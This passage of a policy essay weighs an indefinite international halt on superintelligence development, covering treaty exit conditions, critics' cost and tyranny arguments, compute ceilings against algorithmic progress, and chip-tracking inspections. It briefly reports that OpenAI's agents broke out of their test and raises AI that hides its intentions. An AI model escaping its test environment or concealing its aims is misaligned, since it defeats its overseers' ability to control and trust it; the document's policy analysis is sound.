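The first two conditions are hard to reconcile with the view of Yudkowsky and Soares. A consensus among today's scientists is weak evidence if they are as easily fooled as the alchemists, who also had one. A record of solved problems is better evidence, but during a halt researchers could earn it only on weak models, and they might then fail on a strong one. The conditions would be more convincing if the people forming the consensus had first shown, on some other question, the unusually good judgement that enhancement is supposed to provide.

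Bourgon writes that regulators may find it hard to tell when it is safe to go ahead, and that enhancement or emulation would largely avoid this difficulty because its success is easier to recognise. But recognising that success would only show that the new researchers are ready, and officials of ordinary intelligence would still have to decide whether to believe them.

Finke asks how governments could write such conditions into a treaty, and warns that people on both sides will try to cheat. Companies that want to resume would try to satisfy the wording but not the purpose. Opponents of AI might try to keep the halt in place after the danger had passed. If the treaty required a period without AI accidents, for example, someone could cause one deliberately. If it required a global project that included a particular country, that country could prolong the halt by refusing to join.

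The most widely supported proposal with conditions is the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, whose two conditions are scientific consensus and public support. More than 71,000 people had signed it by July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They range from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

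The Statement's brevity probably helped. It does not estimate how long a scientific consensus would take or say who would judge it, so people who expect one in five years and people who expect none ever can both sign. Its second condition is independent of the first, since the public might still refuse a design that scientists agreed was safe. In polls cited by *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That suggests many people would accept superintelligence once convinced it met that condition, though agreeing with a condition in a poll is easier than trusting experts who say it has been met.

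### If the conditions can never be met

If alignment is impossible, or possible only for minds that no one will ever produce, the halt becomes in effect a permanent ban, which the halt's founders thought would be a tragedy.

MIRI's draft treaty would produce this result almost automatically. The United States and China would govern the treaty by unanimous consent, and any fundamental change would need both countries to agree. A conference would review the treaty every three years, but the treaty would remain in force even if the conference agreed on nothing. Finke adds that a treaty with no termination clause also usually stays in force until all the parties consent to end it.

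Most treaties offer little guidance on when to end a halt. Finke examined major agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit clauses are mainly for states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke recommends the opposite default to MIRI's for a treaty that caps computing power. The treaty would last five years, while a new organisation proposed conditions for raising the cap. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. This protects people from a halt that nobody has chosen. But if the research cannot succeed, no honest condition can be met, so governments may well fail to agree. Development could then resume with the danger unchanged. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% should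 much prefer MIRI's default.

A treaty could keep MIRI's default and still make the choice explicit. It could require governments, at every third or fourth review, to publish what the research had achieved, say whether they still expected a way out, and vote on what to fund next. The halt would continue whatever the result. If someone proved that alignment was impossible, the governments could openly adopt a permanent ban and explain why, or decide to take the risk.

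Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as necessary, but say this may not be practical, because a country outside the treaty or a secret project inside it might get close to superintelligence. World leaders might then have to compare the danger of letting that project succeed with the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. If alignment had no solution, the superintelligence would be unaligned either way, and leaders would be choosing only who built it.

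## The case against an indefinite halt: its costs and the power it requires

Opponents of an indefinite halt argue that it would do serious harm even if it worked. They say it would delay the cures and wealth that AI could bring, and that governments would need great power over their citizens to maintain it. The three critics who have argued this most fully also rate the danger from AI much lower than Yudkowsky or Yampolskiy do.

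### Why a pause might never end

Matthew Barnett made the case against an indefinite pause in the 2023 debate on pauses. He defined advanced AI as AI that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. By an indefinite pause he meant legal restrictions that delay the spread of such AI by more than ten years, compared with leaving AI alone, and that have no fixed or predictable end date, though they need not be permanent. He put the chance that society would impose such restrictions at between 10% and 50%.

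Governments could halt AI indefinitely without meaning to. They might pass an open-ended law, keep extending a temporary one, as has happened with other technologies, or regulate AI so strictly that nobody can build it. Barnett expected a temporary halt to be extended by default. Many people fear an AI that hides its intentions, and he knew of no way to prove that a system isn't doing so. If companies had to prove this, he thought they might fail for decades or even centuries.

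Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm. He thought an indefinite pause would be substantially worse, and probably harmful overall, because each extra year of research would bring less benefit while the harms kept growing. If a pause lasted for centuries, people might come to see technological standstill as natural and never build advanced AI.

Whether the benefits of a halt shrink over time depends on what the research needs. If it needs a generation of enhanced scientists, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, most of the benefit would come late in the halt.

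### Research without new models

Nora Belrose argued in the same debate, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), that a pause would damage the research it was meant to help. Researchers learn by trying a method on a model and correcting it based on what the model does. A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have confined them to models that she thought they could already align fairly well. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had no general AI to study and relied mostly on theory, much of which she considers useless or misleading. She expected a pause to bring back those conditions.

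MIRI's leaders take the failure of their own research push as a sign that alignment is hard, while Belrose attributes it to theorists having nothing to experiment on. The failure is consistent with either explanation.

Her argument has lost some force since 2023. Amodei thinks today's models misbehave in ways that are useful to study, and MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing models. A halt now would therefore leave researchers with far better models to study than GPT-4, though they would still lack the stronger models whose behaviour is in dispute.

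Bostrom builds a similar idea into one of his models of when to launch superintelligence. In the model, safety improves at a moderate rate until AGI exists. It then improves very fast for weeks or months, because researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them, and after a few years it almost stops improving. The best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it fully. But Bostrom assumes this burst of progress and has no data on how large it would be.

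Belrose also feared that AI progress would restart explosively after a pause, as Bostrom warns. If the chip performance that a given sum buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will be 16 times higher after ten years and 256 times higher after twenty. Developers would then have little time to correct mistakes in each new model. This concern applies to a pause that does not restrict chips, and most proposals in 2023 did not. Belrose also assumed that only some countries would pause. A commenter on *AI pause will likely backfire* called this assumption a straw man, saying that campaigners wanted a stopgap on the way to stronger international rules.

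### A ban that leads to a government project

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan, objects to the Statement on Superintelligence's condition that a ban should last until scientists agree that the work will be safe. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 debate, he argued that nobody can establish safety by speculation, and that somebody has to build at least large parts of a superintelligence and study them in a constrained setting. Under a ban, he argued, that work would go to an officially approved group, perhaps a cartel of governments. According to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*, Ball had already called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", since governments also control armies and police.

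Ball objects less to an outright ban. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025) quotes an exchange in which Ball said he would have stayed silent if the Statement had read "we shouldn't do this ever". This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball.

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, replied in the debate that governments should treat AI like medicines or nuclear reactors. Before building a reactor, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, Stuart Russell similarly describes the Statement as a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

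This only partly answers Ball. Engineers can calculate a reactor's risk in advance because they understand the physics, but nobody has an equivalent theory of trained models. Until such a theory exists, the evidence has to come from building them, and somebody has to decide who may build. MIRI's own draft partly supports Ball, since it suggests a globally monitored AI project as one of the conditions for ending the halt.

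Ball also doubts that lawmakers can define superintelligence. He expects that by about 2030 an AI will have largely solved mathematics, will reason about law and write code better than any person, and will speed up AI research, all without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. Under many plausible definitions of superintelligence, a ban would cover that AI. Tegmark would avoid the problem by having the law list unacceptable harms and requiring companies to show that their systems won't cause them. Ball replied that every industry threatened by AI would turn to the regulator enforcing such a law, and that companies might soon have to prove that a model would not put anyone out of work.

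He accepts that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst disasters, because the damages would exceed any company's assets. But he has not seen a persuasive account of how AI would cause extinction.

### What waiting costs

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. Halting development, like refusing the surgery, is also dangerous, especially for people who are too old or ill to wait for a safer version.

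Barnett returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He accepts that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would not accept ten years' delay for one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. At the present death rate, about 620 million would die, which is still far more than one percent of humanity, or 80 million people.

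The same arithmetic gives a break-even point. Suppose that superintelligence would end all deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly, and that p is the chance that it goes badly. A year's delay then saves lives on balance if it lowers p by more than

(62 million ÷ 8 billion) × (1 − p) ≈ 0.78 × (1 − p) percentage points.

The more likely an AI catastrophe is, the less progress safety research has to make to justify waiting. If the probability is 10%, the research has to lower it by 0.7 percentage points a year. If it is 90%, less than a tenth of a point a year is enough, because most of the people who seem to die because of the delay would have died in the catastrophe without it.

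Barnett thinks that p is very low and that delay would hardly change it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and corrected the next version. A halt interrupts this process. The argument is good for faults that people survive, but it does not answer Yudkowsky's point that a fatal fault in a superintelligence would leave nobody to correct the next version. Barnett also saw no evidence that the good behaviour of current models was an act. He wrote this six months before OpenAI's agents broke out of their test. That incident showed serious misbehaviour, though not necessarily long-planned deception.

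A halt would also make people poorer than they might have been. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares it to pausing electricity in 1880. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human labour would multiply the growth rate by ten or more. After twenty years, an economy growing by 3% a year is 1.8 times as large, and one growing by 30% is about 190 times as large.

A commenter on the essay expects growth to exceed 5% a year even if AI stops improving in 2027, because companies would adapt existing models to robots. At 5%, the economy would be 2.7 times as large after twenty years. Another participant doubts that robots would spread so fast, and notes that limiting the supply of chips would make robots more expensive to train.

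Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would keep some of these benefits by leaving current AI in use and making explicit exceptions for safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Barnett doubts that specialised AI can do much of what people hope for. In a March 2026 comment on his essay, he predicts that AlphaFold, which works out the shapes of proteins, will do much less for human health than general agents that could take on many kinds of job. He argues that new medicine depends on whole industries. More money for medical research in 1925, for example, would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because nobody could yet make enough liquid helium. He also thinks general agents are risky for the same reason they are useful, so removing the danger would also remove some of the usefulness.

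Medical progress without AGI could greatly reduce the risk of dying during a halt. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that such progress will cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. A wait of 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now. A government that expects a long halt therefore has a strong reason to fund research on ageing from the start.

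### The power to enforce a halt

In his 2023 essay, Barnett argued that a country that defied the halt might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. To enforce a halt against that incentive, states would probably need something like a world government, and might have to go to war with countries that refused to join. As training became cheaper, inspectors would have to watch more people and smaller machines. To stop algorithms from improving, governments would have to suppress what most people regard as free speech.

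He concluded, with some uncertainty, that only a global police state could plausibly maintain a halt for more than a few decades. He also worried that the effects of such a state would outlast it, and pointed out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans long after the end of communism.

Belrose shares this fear and counts permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom argues that if an international ban is loosely enforced, development continues in secret or in the least cooperative states. Tight enforcement would prevent anyone from resuming development anywhere, so a temporary ban may become permanent, and the enforcers may eventually become a totalitarian government.

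One reader told Barnett that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. Barnett had already written that the prospect of such rule counts against an indefinite pause either way, as a reason to expect the pause to fail or as a measure of the harm it would do. He is right, but critics cannot give both objections full weight, because a halt that voters abandon after fifteen years has not produced a permanent tyranny.

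Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates far more. They argue that a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and if it were aligned, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. Robert Wiblin's interview with Ball includes a related worry about dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies reach market values of $50 trillion. So Ball and MIRI both fear concentrated power, but they disagree about who is most likely to abuse it.

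The draft treaty's monitoring is also much narrower than a police state's. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The limits on research would affect people with rare skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands worldwide. Scher and colleagues defend these limits partly as a way to protect everyone else's privacy. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those.

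These limits seem tolerable while dangerous AI needs a large data centre. They are less reassuring about the fiftieth year of a halt, when somebody may have found a cheaper method despite the rules. Governments would then have to monitor many more people or accept that the halt might fail.

### How futility changes the costs

If nobody can ever control a superintelligence, people lose much less by not building one, because the cures that a controlled one would bring were never available. In the break-even formula, the number of lives lost to a year's delay falls towards zero as p approaches 100%. If p is below 100%, an uncontrolled superintelligence might still happen to be kind, and a halt gives up that chance.

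An uncontrolled superintelligence need not be deadly, however. Barnett expected in 2023 that commercial training would make most advanced AIs more ethical than most people. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* predicts peaceful coexistence, and treats AIs as new inhabitants of a world that has always included non-humans. Someone who believes this can accept that alignment research is futile and still oppose a halt. To persuade them, supporters of a halt need evidence that uncontrolled AI is dangerous, which the failure of alignment research does not provide.

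For those who think AGI dangerous, several objections to a halt no longer apply if alignment is impossible. A halt cannot hold back safety research that was never going to succeed. Bostrom's plan to hurry to AGI would be a disaster, because the burst of safety progress would never come and the system would already exist. Ball's government project would have no safe design to find, so a ban should cover it too. Bostrom also worries that officials might keep putting off the launch and that a brief moratorium would become permanent, but in this case a permanent moratorium is the right result.

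A well-known argument for delay also fails if the research cannot succeed. In 2003 Bostrom argued that the future could hold so many lives that a delay of more than ten million years might be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. With futile research, the risk is the same after ten million years as it is today, so a delay that ends in a launch does not benefit the distant future.

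The same reasoning still supports never building superintelligence, since humanity might have a long future without it. Barnett objects that AIs that replaced humanity could settle the galaxy. Their victory would then be a disaster for the eight billion people now alive, but would not leave the universe empty. This would console only people who value a future without humans. Bostrom's 2026 paper does not resolve the question, because he set the long-term perspective aside for later work that he says he may never do.

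An indefinite halt would still give up the benefits of AI weaker than superintelligence. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would begin before anyone built an AGI able to automate AI research, which is some way short of superintelligence. If people could have controlled the systems between that point and superintelligence, they would lose the cures and growth those systems would have brought. Ball's problem of definition also becomes more serious, because a line drawn in the wrong place could deprive people of useful AI for as long as the halt lasts. Someone who is only 80% sure that the research is futile should still count as lost a fifth of the benefits that a controlled superintelligence would have brought.

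The danger of tyranny also remains, and MIRI's best answer to it is weaker if superintelligence cannot be aligned. Scher and colleagues compare their treaty with a world in which a few people own an aligned superintelligence. That world could not then come about, because whoever built a superintelligence would lose control along with everyone else. Less capable AI could still concentrate power, but a government enforcing the halt could use it too.

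The main choice is then between risking tyranny and risking catastrophe. Barnett agreed in 2023 that a clearly imminent global AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state, but he did not think the evidence showed that one was imminent.

Suppose that superintelligence has a 90% chance of causing catastrophe, and that someone builds it as soon as a halt breaks down. If the risk of breakdown is 1% a year, the halt has a 37% chance of lasting a century, so it lowers the chance of catastrophe in that time by about 33 percentage points. Someone who thought permanent tyranny as bad as extinction could then accept up to 33 points of extra risk of tyranny. If the risk of breakdown is 5% a year, they could accept only about half a point, leaving aside the value of the years before the halt failed. Strict enforcement is therefore easiest to justify if it makes a halt last for generations, but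 a halt that long also gives officials the most time to abuse their powers.

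## Whether a ceiling on computing power can hold as algorithms improve

How much power governments need to enforce a halt depends on how many organisations have enough chips to build the forbidden AI. Today that takes thousands of specialised chips, so a legal ceiling on training compute directly affects only a few companies. But researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the ceiling stays fixed, developers can build more capable AI beneath it every year, and a secret project needs fewer chips to build the forbidden AI. A short pause may end before this matters, but governments enforcing an indefinite halt would have to deal with it for as long as the halt lasts.

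### The limits in MIRI's draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sorts training runs by size:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval, inspectors monitor the run, and only techniques on an official list are allowed.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents must keep them in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Hidden hardware of that size is therefore a poor way to carry out a prohibited run, at least with today's algorithms.

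Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low to leave a margin in case algorithms improved. For comparison, training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best available in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The researchers would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP covers further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. Someone who wanted to break the rules could start from one of these models instead of training a new one from scratch.

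### How fast the requirement falls

Hernandez and Brown found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. The decline has been faster for language models. In 2024, Anson Ho and others estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been falling about threefold a year, and MIRI's draft relies on this figure.

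A newer estimate is about sixfold. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k is how much capability extra computation buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore reduced the computation needed each year by a factor of

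e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The result is very uncertain, mainly because the three families of Meta models give different values of k. The plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. It warns that the underlying data are poor and that some models do better on tests than in real use.

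Recent models also suggest that the fall has been fast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article. The largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. A ceiling set at 10^26 that year, to freeze AI at its current level, would have allowed most of the 2026 Claude models.

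### What sixteen chips could do

Suppose a secret project has 16 chips, the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored sites. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the project gets 40% of that in practice. In a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, it can perform

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today is out of reach by a factor of 500. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the project catches up after

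log(500) ÷ log(g) years.

This is a little under six years at threefold improvement and about three and a half at sixfold. The same calculation shows when the draft's two thresholds would stop excluding that capability:

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Monitored run of 10^24 FLOP | 16 hidden chips for a year | Unmonitored run of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 5.7 years | 8.4 years |
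| Sixfold | 2.6 years | 3.5 years | 5.1 years |
| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 2.7 years | 4.0 years |

The assumptions about the chips have little effect on the date. Scher and colleagues assume less precise arithmetic and better use of the hardware. Together these give about two and a half times as much computation, but they bring the date forward by less than a year.

The starting figure of 10^26 matters more. Training the largest models in 2025 took roughly that much computation, and nobody knows how much a dangerous one would need. If it needed a thousand times as much with today's methods, it would be about 12 years before the 16 chips could train it if algorithms improved threefold a year, and just over seven if they improved sixfold. That might be long enough for a ten-year pause, but not for a halt that has to last for generations.

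The example also assumes that the secret project learns about each improvement. Companies keep many of their methods secret, so the project might lag by some years. But it could save a lot of computation by starting from a downloaded model. Sixteen chips could use up the draft's entire 10^23 FLOP allowance for further training in about six months.

### Lowering the ceiling

Governments could lower the limits as algorithms improve, and MIRI's draft provides for this. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both accepted it.

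But the limits would soon reach ordinary computers. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the ceiling would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in just over four years to prevent training runs from reaching the same capability. The chip limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years. After ten years it would be less than a three-thousandth of an H100, which is less computing power than an ordinary laptop has.

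Enforcement gets harder as the ceiling falls. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They also doubt that anyone could monitor home computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that, as algorithms improve, inspectors must either monitor more and more computing power or monitor a great deal of it from the start.

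In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss instead of computation. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A better algorithm lowers the loss even with the same amount of computation, so a limit on loss would not need constant revision as algorithms improve. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* includes a comment from an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, who called this better than limiting computation alone.

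Kaplan objects that loss does not reflect the later stages of training, which now add much of a model's ability. In one of his examples, reported by IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127. In another, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. He would combine several measures, including tests of finished models. That could work for companies that admit auditors, but a secret project will not report its loss or submit to tests. With the 16 hidden chips, therefore, governments can limit only the hardware.

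### Banning the research

MIRI's draft therefore also tries to stop the improvements themselves. Besides better training methods for general AI, it restricts research into:

- ways to spread training over many small sites, or otherwise avoid the limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Officials would divide this work into research they monitor and research they ban. States would have to prevent people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research. The draft's exceptions for specialised AI apply here too, so research on drug discovery, for example, could continue.

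Scher and colleagues think that relatively few people, probably hundreds, are essential to frontier AI development. They count about 2,700 people credited on six leading models and estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in all. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, the most relevant chip companies employ about a million, and millions more have some technical knowledge of AI. Governments could plausibly keep track of 5,000 people through interviews and employment records, but it would be much harder to watch everyone who might have a useful idea.

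There are precedents for keeping dangerous knowledge secret. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as restricted from the moment anyone creates it. The United States also controlled the export of cryptographic methods, though it relaxed those controls in 1996. But many people already know how to train large AI models, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

A ban also has to define the forbidden work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, attempt this for a slowdown. They would restrict the computing power that companies use to improve AI, and they treat activities that need little computation as negligible. This is sensible for a slowdown of a few years, but a ban intended to last for decades cannot ignore such activities, because people can invent a better algorithm without a large data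 centre.

The longer the halt should last, the stricter the ban on algorithmic research must be. If the computing power required starts at 500 times what 16 chips can do in a year, it can fall by 46% a year and still take ten years to reach that level. For the limit to hold for fifty years, the requirement can fall by only 12% a year, and for a century, by only 6%. If algorithms improve threefold each year, it falls by 67% a year. A ten-year pause therefore needs to slow algorithmic research considerably, but a century-long halt has to stop almost all of it.

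The ban also has to stay in force throughout. If governments relaxed it for four years and research returned to its old pace, the margin would shrink from a factor of 500 to about six. Bringing back the ban would not restore the margin, because people would still know what they had learned. That might not matter if safety researchers had found a solution by then, but if their work is futile, every algorithmic improvement makes the halt permanently harder to keep.

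AI itself could make the ban harder to enforce by speeding up AI research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that most of the acceleration probably came from AI systems doing AI research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes that METR does not think AI can yet make the most important contributions on its own.

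The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves existing models in use. In 2025, they thought these models were not obviously capable enough to help much in building superintelligence. They also wrote that once AI could substantially automate its own development, governments would need to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones. A halt that began now would probably have to control use too, at least for the strongest models. Officials would then have to distinguish requests for ordinary programming help from requests for a better training method.

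### Do the improvements depend on scale?

The research ban is the most intrusive part of the draft, and recent evidence suggests it may be less necessary than MIRI thinks. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without well-known algorithmic improvements. Most of these improvements helped about equally at every model size tested, and together they reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

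The main exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which began replacing an older design in 2017. In the experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the older design's computation to reach an easy target, and about a 29th to reach a harder one that took more computation. Projecting this trend to the training runs of 2017 gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

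Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the algorithmic improvement they can account for up to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to the transformer and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs grow. Much of the progress may therefore have come from using a few ideas with more computing power, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. If so, a ceiling on computing power would also slow the improvement of algorithms.

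Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this to MIRI's draft. From 2017 to 2025, as training runs grew, efficiency rose by a factor of about 21,400. If training runs had been held at 10^18 FLOP, it would have risen by a factor of only 155, doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. Forethought concludes that a hard ceiling would work better than MIRI expects, and that the case for banning research is therefore weaker.

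At one doubling every 13 months, the 16 chips in the example would catch up after almost ten years. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so progress would be much slower if nobody invented anything comparable. A ceiling without a research ban might be enough for a ten-year pause, but a much longer halt would still need a ban unless progress almost stopped on its own.

But in a year, 16 chips could perform about 15 times as much computation as the 2023 training runs for which Gundlach and colleagues calculate most of their large gains. A secret project with 16 chips could therefore make good use of inventions that need scale. The remaining hope is that researchers would make fewer such inventions while computing power stopped growing.

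The evidence that algorithmic progress depends on scale is suggestive at best. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and that their conclusions extrapolate this by a factor of 100,000. The experiments also leave out better training data and most of the later stages of training. Epoch AI thinks better data probably explains why models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Forethought suspects that the later stages of training also depend on scale, but says there is no conclusive evidence.

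Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right that long periods of small refinements are interrupted by rare, large changes, a ceiling on computing power may not be safe. A steady threefold improvement at least gives governments time to see that the ceiling is failing. A new design as important as the transformer could use up much of the 500-fold margin at once, after years in which the ceiling had seemed secure.

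The same research gives reason to doubt plans that let computing power grow. Forethought notes that Plan A, which the scenario *AI 2040* recommends, would raise the largest training runs from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while trying to slow improvements in algorithms. Larger runs would make good methods easier to notice, since even a clumsy transformer easily beats the older design at today's scale. They would also allow improvements that do not work on smaller runs. Anyone who wants a halt to last as long as possible therefore has a reason to hold computing power down from the start.

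### A method that needs few chips

All these estimates describe improvements to the present way of building AI. A different method might need far less computation from the start. Scher and colleagues think other methods probably would, and admit that their agreement would fail if one succeeded. They point out that people learn from far less data than today's models do, so much more efficient learning must be possible, but this does not show that anyone is close to working out how to achieve it.

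The draft treaty could extend its research ban to other approaches, such as copying the wiring of brains or evolving programs by trial and error, if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that banning only machine learning would be a mistake because researchers might race ahead with methods the ban did not cover. It adds that enforcement could become substantially harder if one of those methods needed few AI chips.

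A large training project might be detected through its hardware, electricity use or staff, but research on a new method might need only a few people and ordinary computers. Officials would also have to recognise a dangerous idea before anyone had shown that it worked. Gundlach and colleagues warn that scale-dependent improvements can look modest in small experiments. Officials could therefore approve a technique that seemed harmless, and a secret project could later discover its full effect by running it on a larger machine.

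Nobody can reliably estimate this danger, and lowering the compute ceiling would not reduce it, but even a small risk would matter. If the research ban left a 0.2% chance each year that someone would find and use such a method, the chance over a century would be about 18%. For a halt to have a 90% chance of lasting that long, the total risk from all causes can be no more than 10%, and this risk alone would exceed that.

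## Finding hidden projects and stopping open defiance

A limit on computing power works only if inspectors know where the chips are and governments act against anyone who breaks the rules. During a ten-year pause, a system that catches most violations may be good enough, because a secret project has little time to finish, but if alignment research cannot succeed, inspectors have to keep catching violations for generations.

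### Locating the chips

Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, each government would order everyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to report them. It would check the reports against the sales records of chip makers and distributors. Other countries would then check that government's count with satellites, spies and inspections.

Large sites are hard to hide because they need so much electricity. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Inspectors would also visit other heavy users of power, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had turned one into a data centre. Small sites use too little power to stand out, so governments would look for them by paying owners to hand over chips, watching the black market and having undercover officers pose as buyers and sellers.

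The search would start with the largest clusters, which could break the rules soonest:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the banned amount of training | Deadline for locating it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | About 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except for the largest clusters, inspectors would find each group at about the time it could finish its first banned run. This timetable assumes that governments have been tracking chips for some time before the treaty takes effect.

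Governments could do all this with existing methods, but the illegal trade in chips suggests how much they might miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That is roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power, though the true number of H100-equivalents could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) traces restricted chips that still reach China through universities and through Southeast Asia. Selling such chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese authorities have had little reason to look for them. A treaty would give them a reason, unless the government itself was hiding the chips.

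New chips are easier to track because so few companies are involved in producing them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would track every chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

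*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares similar rules in Plan A to American controls on addictive medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections. The comparison seems fair while so few companies can make the chips. But China is already building its own supply chain, and over a century many more countries might learn to build their own.

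### Checking what the chips do

The draft lets people keep running existing models, so inspectors must be able to distinguish running a model from training a new one. They could measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun a sample of the operator's declared work to see whether the results match. A simpler method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With 2025 algorithms, chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one, so slow cables would prevent training.

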